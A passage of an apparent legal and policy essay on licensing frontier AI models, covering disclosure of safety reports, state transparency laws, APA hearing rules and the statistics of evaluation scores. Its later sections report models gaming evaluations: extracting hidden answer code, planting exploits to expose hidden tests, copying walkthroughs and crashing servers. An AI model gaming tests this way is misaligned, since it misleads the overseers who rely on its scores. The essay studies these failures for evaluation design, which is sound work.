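Suppose a journalist asks for item A, the safety report. The report probably counts as commercial. In *Public Citizen v. FDA* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington said that safety data on artificial eye lenses were commercial because the manufacturers needed the data to get approval to sell the lenses.

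The regulator would then have to go through the report passage by passage. Anything the developer has already put in its system card, the public account of a model's tests and safeguards that usually accompanies a release, is no longer confidential. A description of how the developer selected its training data is confidential and would stay secret. A table showing that outside testers defeated the safeguards in four hours, which the developer has presumably kept private, is harder to classify. If the regulator promised confidentiality on its application form, Exemption 4 probably covers the table, and the Trade Secrets Act would stop officials from releasing it anyway.

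The wording of the form therefore matters a lot. The regulator could instead tell applicants in advance that it publishes test results and known weaknesses. The developer would then have sent the table without an assurance of privacy, although *Argus Leader* left open whether such information might still be confidential. Congress could settle this by listing in the licensing statute what the regulator must publish. The list would also supply the legal authority that the government lacked in *Chrysler*.

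Advance notice would also make disclosure easier to defend under the Constitution, which requires the government to pay compensation when it takes property. That property can include trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the disclosure of its test data. The Supreme Court held that disclosing data the company submitted after Congress had set the disclosure rules was not a taking, because the company knew the terms when it applied. But disclosing data it had submitted earlier, under a statutory promise of secrecy, could be a taking.

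The result of Test B is easier to publish because the regulator produced it, so Exemption 4 covers only the parts that would reveal the developer's secrets. The regulator would still want to withhold the test questions. The public might then see the failing score while the developer's favourable report stayed confidential, but the developer could prevent this by agreeing to release the report.

### Developers as publishers in California and New York

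California avoids many of these disputes by having developers publish their own documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must post a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also post summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose whether outside evaluators were involved. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can satisfy this duty.

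Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

More sensitive material goes only to the state. Every three months, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The Act, as published on Counsel Stack, exempts both the summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records law.

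New York's RAISE Act will work similarly from January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as closer to California's law than the original was, though it gives a new state office rulemaking power. As in California, developers may redact sensitive passages if they explain why, and must keep the full versions for five years, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The version Hochul signed in December 2025, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* reproduces, also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. A licensing statute should have the same rule, because a published score isn't much use to a researcher who can't repeat the test.

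Nobody routinely checks what the developer has removed, which is the weakness of this design. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, criticized the law for providing no systematic way to verify compliance and for leaving enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The attorney general could presumably sue over an unjustified redaction, but would first need a reason to suspect one.

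There is little evidence yet about how well SB 53 works. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, with companies disclosing their practices and public bodies verifying them. They call it a critical first step, but they think California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents. They also say California must decide early on how detailed a framework needs to be. So the state has required companies to publish frameworks before working out what a sufficient one looks like or who will check it.

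The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies, found that five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. California's Office of Emergency Services is due to send the legislature its first annual report on incidents in January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and that report may contain the first official figures.

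### Redactions under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large AI developers to publish outside reviews of their safety practices. Each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether the framework and the developer's safeguards were adequate. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have less chance to soften it. Within 30 days of receiving an audit or assessment report, the developer would have to post a summary and a redacted copy.

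Sections 4(f) and 5(m) require the developer to describe and justify its redactions. The permitted grounds are similar to California's but also include the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms", a phrase that could cover almost any description of a safeguard. In the invented application, much of the dispute is about how strong the safeguards are, and a developer might black out the passage that shows they fail. Section 5(m) limits redactions in assessment reports to what is "reasonably necessary", but section 4(f), which covers the annual audits, doesn't contain those words.

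Under section 5(j), if the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general considers a redaction in an assessment report too broad, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must review it within 30 days and may read the original in private. The Under Secretary can also start a review. The section doesn't specify what happens if the Under Secretary finds a redaction improper, though a developer that posts an improperly redacted report would apparently violate the Act and face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. Journalists and researchers have no right to ask for a review.

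The annual audits have no such procedure, and the drafting is muddled. Section 4(f) requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts, while section 4(c)(5) gives the Under Secretary access only to a redacted audit report.

Section 5(r) exempts the assessment reports and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives from FOIA. The public would therefore get the developer's redacted copy, and a requester could not ask a judge to decide whether the redactions were justified. The Under Secretary would be the only reviewer, and might already have relied on the report. A blanket exemption seems unnecessary, since Exemption 4 would protect the trade secrets anyway. Congress could limit it to confidential annexes that describe how to attack a model. (The clause may need redrafting in any case. Since 2009, FOIA has required new secrecy statutes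 to cite the paragraph that contains Exemption 3, and section 5(r) cites only FOIA as a whole.)

Illinois will require developers to publish redacted summaries of their annual audits but give the full reports to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The article says these duties start in January 2028, a year later than The Paypers reported, and that only registration and a ban on false statements start in 2027.

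### The Food and Drug Administration's refusal letters

When the FDA declines to approve a medicine, it sends the company a "complete response letter", which lists the problems and, where possible, what the company could do about them. For decades the FDA generally kept these letters confidential, although it published its reviews of many of the medicines it approved. In July 2025 it released about 200 letters for products that it had later approved. In September it added about 90 more, including letters for products it had not approved, and promised to publish new ones soon after sending them. It removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publishing the letters.

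Companies had not reliably reported the refusals they received. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 statements about deficiencies, and the press releases included matching statements for only 93 of them, or 14%. In 11 cases the company issued no press release. The FDA called for a new clinical trial to test safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and the companies mentioned this for 19 of them.

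An AI regulator could follow this example fairly easily. Its letter in the invented case would give the 30% score, the 25% limit, any security failures the inspector found and, in general terms, the specialist's doubts. It wouldn't need to reproduce the developer's report or explain how to carry out an attack. The FDA's regulations restrict what it may disclose about unapproved applications, so a drug company might bring a *Chrysler* suit if it thought the agency had redacted too little. An AI statute that expressly required publication would reduce the risk of a similar suit.

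Publishing only refusal letters would not expose the miscounted test described at the start of this section, because the regulator granted that licence. The regulator would also have to publish its reasons for approvals, including how close each model came to the limit.

| | California and New York | FRONTIER Act assessment reports | FDA refusal letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the document | The developer | A licensed verifier | The regulator |
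| Who redacts it | The developer | The developer | The regulator |
| Who can contest a redaction | The state attorney general, by suing | The Under Secretary or an attorney general | Anyone, through a FOIA request and then a lawsuit |

### Whether publication makes developers less candid

Developers may write less, and more vaguely, if they expect competitors, journalists and opposing lawyers to read their submissions. The regulator could then get worse evidence than it would have received in confidence.

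A separate California law on training data, AB 2013, provides some support for this. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind their models. Industry groups had objected that detailed disclosure would help competitors copy developers' methods, according to Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect*. The first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were general, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). But the law required only a summary, and a company that is vague in public might still give more detail to a regulator that could refuse it a licence.

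Developers were not especially open before the law required them to be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave 12 developers scores ranging from 0% to 77% for their commitments to share evaluation results. None had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

The best evidence against the objection comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. Four of the largest developers were evidently willing to cooperate despite the prospect of publication. But they had volunteered, and the same paper warns that the risk of disclosure may make developers less willing to do so. It recommends giving developers narrow redaction rights while evaluators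 keep editorial control and explain whether any redaction affects their conclusions. Someone reading about a licence decision could then at least tell whether the redacted material mattered.

A developer that needs a licence has less freedom to withhold information, because the regulator may refuse the licence if the developer's report lacks detail, or penalise the developer if the report is false. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because SB 53 creates a written record that regulators can use if a safety claim later proves false. It concedes that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check them.

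Legal duties work less well when developers avoid creating the evidence in the first place. A developer's lawyers might advise its engineers not to run a test whose result could be published. The regulator can deal with this by specifying the tests in advance or, as with test B, running them itself.

The regulator has no such remedy for incidents inside the company, which it may never discover unless someone reports them. California keeps those reports out of its public records law, and the FRONTIER Act would give Congress only anonymised, aggregated information about them. The case for confidentiality is much stronger for these reports than for the test results a developer submits to get a licence.

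## Whether a licence application would get a trial-type hearing

If the invented case is informal, the regulator can refuse the licence because of a memorandum its specialist finished that morning. If the case is formal, the regulator must first put the memorandum in the hearing record, where the applicant can answer it. Under the same rule, the regulator cannot base its decision on the intelligence report, or on the rival's results while they stay secret.

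For a first licence, formal adjudication mainly adds this exclusive-record rule. Congress let agencies take evidence on initial applications in writing and let staff advise the decision-maker privately. A formal case about a new model might therefore consist mainly of letters and test logs, but the applicant would have seen all the evidence used against it.

Whether formal hearing rules would apply to a frontier AI licence application depends on a statute that Congress hasn't written. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a full licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation. Under 5 U.S.C. § 554(a), the formal rules apply when another statute requires a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". If Congress uses those words in the licensing statute, the formal rules will normally apply. If it writes only "hearing",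 the result is much harder to predict.

### A hearing with no mention of a record

In its manual on the new Act, the Department of Justice (1947) thought that a statute did not trigger the formal rules if it merely allowed an agency to hold whatever hearings it considered necessary. But some licensing statutes required a hearing and did not mention a record. The Warehouse Act, for instance, let the Secretary of Agriculture suspend a warehouseman's licence "after opportunity for hearing". The Department believed that this wording ordinarily required a decision based on the evidence from the hearing. It read "hearing" more loosely in statutes about rulemaking, where a hearing resembles one before a legislative committee, and legislators can consider more than the witnesses' testimony.

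In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway Co* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed the looser reading of "hearing" for rules. The Interstate Commerce Commission had set industry-wide charges for the use of freight cars under a statute that let it make rules "after hearing". It took written submissions but refused to hold oral hearings. The Court held that the statute's words did not require the formal procedures. The Commission had not singled out any railway, so the case doesn't settle what "hearing" means when an agency judges one company's application.

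*Seacoast*, the 1978 dispute over heated water from a nuclear plant, concerned a single application. The court presumed that an adjudicatory hearing subject to judicial review must be on the record unless the statute specifies otherwise. The appeals court in Chicago later took the opposite approach to nuclear licensing in *City of West Chicago v. NRC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had amended a company's licence to handle radioactive waste after considering the city's written objections. The Atomic Energy Act required a "hearing", but the court held that Congress had to indicate clearly that it wanted a formal one. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses nuclear licensing as one of its models for approving AI systems.

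In *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), the Supreme Court required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute the agency administered. "Hearing" is a very ambiguous term, so agencies could then largely choose their own hearing procedure. *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. EPA* (1989), as summarised by the law reporter ELR, is an early example. The EPA used informal hearings for orders requiring hazardous waste sites to clean up leaks, although the statute gave companies a right to a public hearing. The federal appeals court in Washington found this reasonable and dropped its own presumption in favour of formal hearings.

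The EPA then abolished formal hearings for water permits in 2000. When a Massachusetts power station asked for one anyway, the court that had decided *Seacoast* refused to order it. In *Dominion Energy Brayton Point, LLC v. Johnson*, Judge Selya (2006) explained that the *Seacoast* judges had chosen what they thought was the best reading of an unclear statute. Under the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *Brand X*, that reading had to give way to a reasonable later one from the agency. The power company had conceded that the EPA's reading was reasonable. Selya added that he did not disparage *Seacoast*'s reasoning. A 1977 decision from the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had reached the same result as *Seacoast* and formally remained in effect after *Dominion*, according to Lewis & Clark Law School's *Administrative Procedure & Practice*.

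### What *Loper Bright* changes

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). As Mark and Scher explain, judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still give weight to an agency's view if its reasoning is thorough and consistent. An AI regulator therefore couldn't avoid formal hearings just by showing that its preference for informal ones was reasonable.

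*Loper Bright* doesn't automatically restore the hearings that agencies had abolished. The Court said that earlier decisions upholding particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain precedents, and that reliance on *Chevron* isn't enough reason to overrule them. The EPA can therefore presumably keep issuing water permits without trial-type hearings. But no court has interpreted a frontier AI licensing statute, so the first judge to do so would have to find the best reading without deferring to the regulator.

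The applicant could cite *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022), which argues from the research behind the APA that Congress had two stages of adjudication in mind. Investigations, inspections and conferences would settle most cases, and the few remaining disputes would go to a formal hearing. The 1947 manual from the Department of Justice, which had helped to draft the Act, also supports reading "hearing" as a formal one. Jordan (2009), in *Chevron and Hearing Rights*, criticised the use of *Chevron* to decide whether a hearing must be formal, where the agency has an obvious interest in avoiding a trial.

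The regulator would argue from the text that a trial-type hearing is not required. Section 554(a) refers to both a hearing and a decision on the record, and a statute that mentions only a hearing meets just one of those conditions. Congress has also had reason to know since 1973 that omitting "on the record" can matter. *Seacoast* linked a formal record to judicial review, but *Overton Park* and *Camp v. Pitts* show that a court can review an informal decision using the agency's file.

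The regulator's argument is probably a little stronger, since judges now pay close attention to statutory wording. But a court might take two years to decide, and by then the model in dispute would be obsolete. Congress could avoid the lawsuit by wording the statute more clearly, or by expressly letting the regulator choose the form of hearing. *Loper Bright* requires judges to respect such a delegation within its limits.

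### Why a court can't order a fairer procedure

If the proceeding is informal, a judge can't order the regulator to let the applicant question the testers simply because that would be fairer. The leading case is *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978). The agency that licensed nuclear reactors had adopted a rule on the environmental effects of their waste after a hearing without cross-examination. An appeals court struck down part of the rule because it thought the issue deserved a more thorough procedure.

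The Supreme Court reversed in *Vermont Yankee*, holding that, except in extremely rare circumstances, judges may not add procedures to those in the APA unless the Constitution or another statute requires them. The Court worried that agencies would otherwise hold full trials in every case, because they couldn't predict which procedures a judge would later find adequate. *Vermont Yankee* was about rulemaking, but *PBGC v. LTV* applied its reasoning to informal adjudication.

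A judge can still send a refusal back to the regulator for failing to answer an important objection. This doesn't help much if the applicant hadn't seen the logs and so never made the objection.

An existing licence holder could also invoke due process. In *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the APA's formal rules applied to deportation hearings because the Constitution required those hearings, although no statute expressly did. Congress soon exempted deportation cases from those rules, and courts have seldom extended the decision. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have often found that due process requires much less than a trial, so the argument would probably fail for an AI licence.

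### Whether an AI evaluation is a "test"

The applicant might be denied a formal hearing even if Congress copied the APA's exact words. Section 554(a) exempts "proceedings in which decisions rest solely on inspections, tests, or elections", and the Department of Justice read the exemption as applying even when another statute requires a hearing on the record. Its examples were:

- refusing a pilot's certificate
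- refusing or revoking a ship's certificate of seaworthiness
- inspecting locomotives
- grading grain

The committee whose work led to the APA had explained why decisions based on inspections or tests didn't need a trial-type hearing. A grain inspector could testify about what he saw, but the result would still depend on his judgement, so a hearing would give the grain's owner no extra protection. The surest way to grade grain was to have a skilled inspector test it. Some decisions, such as whether a locomotive was fit to run, also had to be made immediately.

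Much of this applies to test B. The obvious way to find out whether a model can complete a simulated attack is to have it try. If the applicant doubts the score, the regulator would probably learn more from another 200 attempts than from a day of cross-examining the tester. The 25% limit also determines whether a given score is a pass or a fail, which leaves less to decide at a hearing.

But an AI test involves more choices than grading grain. The tester decides which tools to give the model, how many attempts to allow and what counts as a success. Two competent testers could honestly get scores of 25% and 40% from the same model. An applicant who disputes those choices has good reason to question the tester. Test B also left logs that other experts can study, whereas an examiner's impression of a pilot's landing is hard to reproduce at a hearing.

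The meaning of "solely" is also unclear. The Department of Justice took it to mean that a test mainly determines every issue in the decision. It pointed out that the exemption must be able to apply even when there is a hearing, since the formal rules cover only cases in which a statute requires one. That is right, but it doesn't show that "solely" means "mainly". A decision can rest solely on a test even if the company had a chance to comment on it, and a modern court would probably read the word more literally.

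If the exemption applies, the APA's formal procedure, including the exclusive-record rule, does not apply. The regulator would still have to hold any hearing the licensing statute requires, but it would have much more freedom to design that hearing.

### Refusing on test B alone, or with the specialist's warning

Suppose the licensing statute requires a decision on the record and the regulator refuses a licence based only on test B. The APA's exemption for decisions that rest solely on tests probably applies if the regulator fixed the attacks, the tools and the rule for counting successes before the test. The regulator's position is weaker if the tester decided afterwards to count a half-finished attack as a success. The regulator could reply that Congress exempted grain inspectors' decisions because they also relied on judgement. If the exemption applies, the APA's hearing rules give the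 applicant no right to see the test logs before the refusal. If it doesn't, the regulator must put the logs it relies on in the hearing record.

If the regulator adds D as a second ground, the exemption probably no longer applies. Even the Department of Justice's generous reading requires a test to be the main basis for every issue, and the specialist's belief that the safeguards will fail is a prediction based on her experience with other systems. She could solve this by attacking the safeguards herself and recording what happened. Her warning would then rest on a test of this model, which would also make it better evidence. The inspector's notes in C are less of a problem because the exemption also covers inspections.

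The regulator therefore has a reason to leave D out of its letter even if D persuaded it, but under *Chenery* it could not then rely on D in court.

A regulator that relied on F might try to use the separate exemption for "military or foreign affairs functions". Mark and Scher think that AI approval rules could fall within a similar exemption from public comment on new rules, and the 1947 manual gives "foreign affairs functions" the same meaning in both exemptions. But according to the manual, statutes rarely, if ever, require hearings for such functions. If Congress had expressly required a civilian agency to hold a hearing before refusing an AI licence, a court would be reluctant to find that the exemption covered the whole case.

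An applicant also needs a real factual dispute to get a hearing. In *Weinberger v. Hynson* (1973), the Supreme Court allowed the FDA to deny hearings to drug companies whose evidence plainly failed to meet the agency's published standards, although it found that Hynson had submitted enough evidence for one. An AI developer that argued only that 30% was safe would be challenging the 25% limit, and the regulator could probably refuse it a hearing. A developer that showed that a target was misconfigured would have a much better claim to one.

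### What the Senate proposed in 2024

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, U.S. Senate bill 5616, shows how a licensing-type law might leave out hearings. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it in December 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and were either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology or hacking.

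A new office in the Commerce Department would have designed an evaluation for developers to run on their own models. The Under Secretary in charge could then start a review of up to 90 days, score the results against standard rubrics and ask for more material. After the review, the Under Secretary could prohibit release if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The developer would get an explanation and could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each within another 90 days. Knowingly releasing a prohibited model could lead to ten years in prison.

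The bill never uses the word "licence", but this makes little difference under the APA. Under the definitions in the House report on the Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 1946), an agency's final decision against a company is an order, even if it is a prohibition. Reaching that decision would be adjudication, and it would be informal because the bill mentions neither a hearing nor a record. The developer would know its own results but might not learn of other evidence, such as a warning from the National Security Agency, until it read the explanation for the decision. The appeal might not help, because the Secretary could confirm or change the decision "as the Secretary considers appropriate", and the bill doesn't require disclosure of the file.

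The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have given decisions to panels of "AI Judges". To decide whether the bill required a trial-type hearing, a court would look at what it required those judges to do rather than rely on their title.

| Wording on hearings | Where it appears | Would it require a formal hearing? |
|---|---|---|
| "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing" | The APA | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
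| Opportunity for hearing, with court review of the hearing transcript | Securities Exchange Act, as of 1947 | Yes, according to the Department of Justice |
| "after opportunity for hearing" | Warehouse Act, as of 1947 | Yes, according to the Department of Justice, but uncertain today |
| "opportunity for public hearing" | Clean Water Act | Yes under *Seacoast*, no under *Dominion* |
| No mention of a hearing | The U.S. Senate's 2024 bill | No |

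### Two clauses with opposite results

Congress could guarantee a formal hearing with a clause like this:

> The Administrator may refuse a licence only on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing, in accordance with sections 554, 556 and 557 of title 5, United States Code. The exemption in section 554(a)(3) does not apply to a refusal under this section.

The last sentence stops the regulator from using the exemption for tests. Congress could choose the informal track with this clause instead:

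> Before refusing a licence, the Administrator shall give the applicant written notice of the proposed grounds and the unclassified evidence for them, and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. Sections 554, 556 and 557 of title 5, United States Code, do not apply to a refusal under this section.

Both clauses cover only refusals, so the regulator could grant a licence without a hearing. The Department of Justice noted that securities and communications law already worked this way in 1947. People who thought a model was too dangerous to release would have to challenge the evidence another way.

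The informal clause would still give the applicant more than the Senate bill, because the applicant would receive the logs of test B and a written version of D before the decision. The regulator could rely on F without disclosing it, subject to whatever the Constitution requires. Under the formal clause, the regulator couldn't use F at all, and it might have to let the applicant question the specialist about D. Neither clause solves the problem of E, because the rival's results are unclassified and the applicant would be entitled to see them if the regulator relied on them.

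## Whether the applicant and a court can check model test results

The 30% score in test B depends on the tester's choice of tools, number of attempts and scoring rule, and also on which version of the model she picked, the instructions she wrote for it and how she handled problems during the test. A different choice at almost any of these steps could have lowered the score to 25%, and the applicant can't contest choices it doesn't know about.

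A test score depends on which version of the model was tested. To test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final version and a "railfree" one, apparently without its safeguards. If the regulator ran test B without safeguards, the score shows what the model could do for someone who stole the weights and removed the safeguards. If the safeguards were on, the score shows what an ordinary user could get out of the model. The score can also depend on which company hosts the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that two hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities.

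### Six successes in 20 attempts

Suppose the model's true success rate on attacks of this kind is 25%, which is just within the limit. In a test of 20 attempts, it would complete six or more about 38% of the time by luck. A more dangerous model with a true rate of 35% would complete five or fewer, and pass, about a quarter of the time.

Statisticians describe this uncertainty with an interval of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For six successes in 20, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval runs from about 12% to about 54%. A model with a true rate at the lower end would score six or more only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate at the upper end would score six or fewer just as rarely. The 25% limit is well inside this interval, so test B alone doesn't show that the model exceeds it.

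The interval would narrow if the tester made more attempts and the score stayed at 30%:

| Result | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 12% to 54% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 200 | 24% to 37% |
| 120 of 400 | 25.5% to 34.8% |

At 400 attempts, the lower end of the interval is just above the limit. But if the true rate were 30%, a test of that size would put the whole interval above the limit only about 60% of the time.

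These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. If the tester ran the same 20 attacks 20 times each, she would learn very precisely how the model does on those attacks but much less about how it would do on others. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with groups of related questions and found that the usual error bars were unreliable when the tests were small. NIST, the US standards agency, has published a statistical method for estimating a model's accuracy beyond the questions in a test. ExecutiveGov reports that, according to NIST, this broader accuracy can differ from accuracy on the test itself and needs a different calculation.

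The formula for the interval matters less in this case. Bowyer and colleagues found that the common textbook formula, which assumes a large sample, gave 95% intervals that contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in tests of 100 questions. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, describes the exact interval's coverage as guaranteed but conservative, which means the interval is often wider than it needs to be. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, which for test B runs from about 15% to 52%. In a closer case, the choice of formula could change the result, so the regulator should choose one before the test.

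A 95% interval also demands more certainty than the law usually does. In a formal case the applicant only has to persuade the regulator that its model is more likely than not to be within the limit. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a simple Bayesian method, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and then updates on the result. On test B it gives a probability of about 74% that the true rate is over 25%. So the result is weak evidence against the model, but it is still evidence, and the applicant has the burden of proof. (With five successes the model would pass, and the same method would still put the probability that it was over the limit at about 57%.)

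If the regulator instead required 95% confidence from whoever had the burden of proof, a test of 20 attempts would rarely be enough. The model would have to succeed at most once for the whole exact confidence interval to fall below 25%, as the applicant would need, and at least ten times for it to fall above 25%, as the regulator would need. Any result from two to nine successes would be inconclusive, and whoever had the burden would lose.

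The regulator can avoid some of this by wording the limit carefully. If the rule prohibits a *score* above 25% on a specified test, a model that scores 30% fails, and the statistics only show that the rule is crude. If the rule limits what the model can do in general, the applicant has a good argument that 20 attempts were too few.

### Tools and settings

A test also measures the harness, the software that connects the model to its task. The harness determines what information the model receives, how much of it the model retains and which tools the model can use.

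In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test built from unfamiliar puzzle games, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations so that earlier work stayed available. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that scores with the Standard harness ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, the best score was 99.9%, and the model scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning switched off.

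ARC Prize publishes both results because the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The licensing regulator has to decide which it needs. For a hacking test the second seems more relevant, since a serious attacker would presumably use the best tools available. But a regulator that compares applicants with each other also needs the first, or one developer may fail only because a better harness raised its model's hacking score.

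People easily mix up results from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's 99.9% circulated next to a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. TNW had itself printed the comparison. The regulator could make the same mistake with the rival's confidential results in item E if it doesn't know how the rival ran its tests.

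OpenAI had already complained about the harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's engineers read some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and noticed that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. After they changed both settings, the score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

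An applicant with access to the logs and settings could do the same, and the objection looks sound. But OpenAI wanted a high score, whereas a developer wants a low one in a hacking test and would have no reason to report that the settings were holding its model back. The regulator's own staff would have to look for that mistake.

### Cheating and the scoring rule

METR gives a model over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the length of task the model would complete half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the model's cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

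METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave an estimate of over 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because METR then had no data for several of the longest tasks.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the general trend in AI and from other scores OpenAI had shared, that the model was not significantly ahead of its competitors. That conclusion may be right, but a court could not check it from the test results, and some of the evidence for it came from the developer.

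The same problem could easily arise in test B. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, searched the logs of its own tests and found models looking up walkthroughs for hacking challenges on the internet. Others crashed a server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the weakness that the test was about. If two of the six successes in test B were of this kind, the result would depend on the scoring rule:

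- counted as successes, 6 of 20, or 30%, and the model fails
- counted as failures, 4 of 20, or 20%, and the model passes
- left out, 4 of 18, or 22%, and the model passes

I doubt one rule would suit both examples. Copying a walkthrough is weak evidence that the model could attack a system nobody has written about. But crashing a server does real harm, to a hospital for example, whether or not the model used the intended weakness. The regulator should decide what each kind of shortcut means for the risk it is trying to measure, preferably before it knows which answer would lead it to refuse the application.

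Testers find these cases only if they read the transcripts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own tests. The review found refusals and faulty tools, both of which can make a model look less capable than it is. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour such as cheating, and suggests using AI tools to help read the transcripts. These tools make mistakes, so the International Network recommends checking a sample of their output against human judgements.

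### Faulty test questions

Sometimes the test itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified was for some time a standard measure of how well models write software. It contains 500 real programming problems, chosen from a larger set after engineers removed the bad ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole test.

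Many of the faulty problems rejected correct answers. In one, the model could pass only if it named a new function `get_annotation`, a name the instructions never mentioned. Others tested for features that the instructions left out.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems as suspicious. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 problems broken (27.4%), and a separate review by software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which reports an independent audit of the whole set, put the share of unsolvable problems at 15% to 24%. So reviewers who could read the problems agreed that the test was flawed but disagreed on how many problems were broken.

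Some of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro raised models' scores, since weak tests let incomplete answers through. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. An audit that looks only at failures, like that of SWE-bench Verified, will mostly find faults that lowered the score. An applicant that contests test B will instead look only at the six successes, so the regulator should review all 20 attempts.

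A purpose-built hacking test may well have fewer faults than a collection of old programming problems. But test B has only 20 targets, and one bad target is enough to change the result. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* shows a modest remedy. Epoch, a research organisation, runs only the 484 problems it has validated on its own systems, and tells readers so.

### Models that recognise a test

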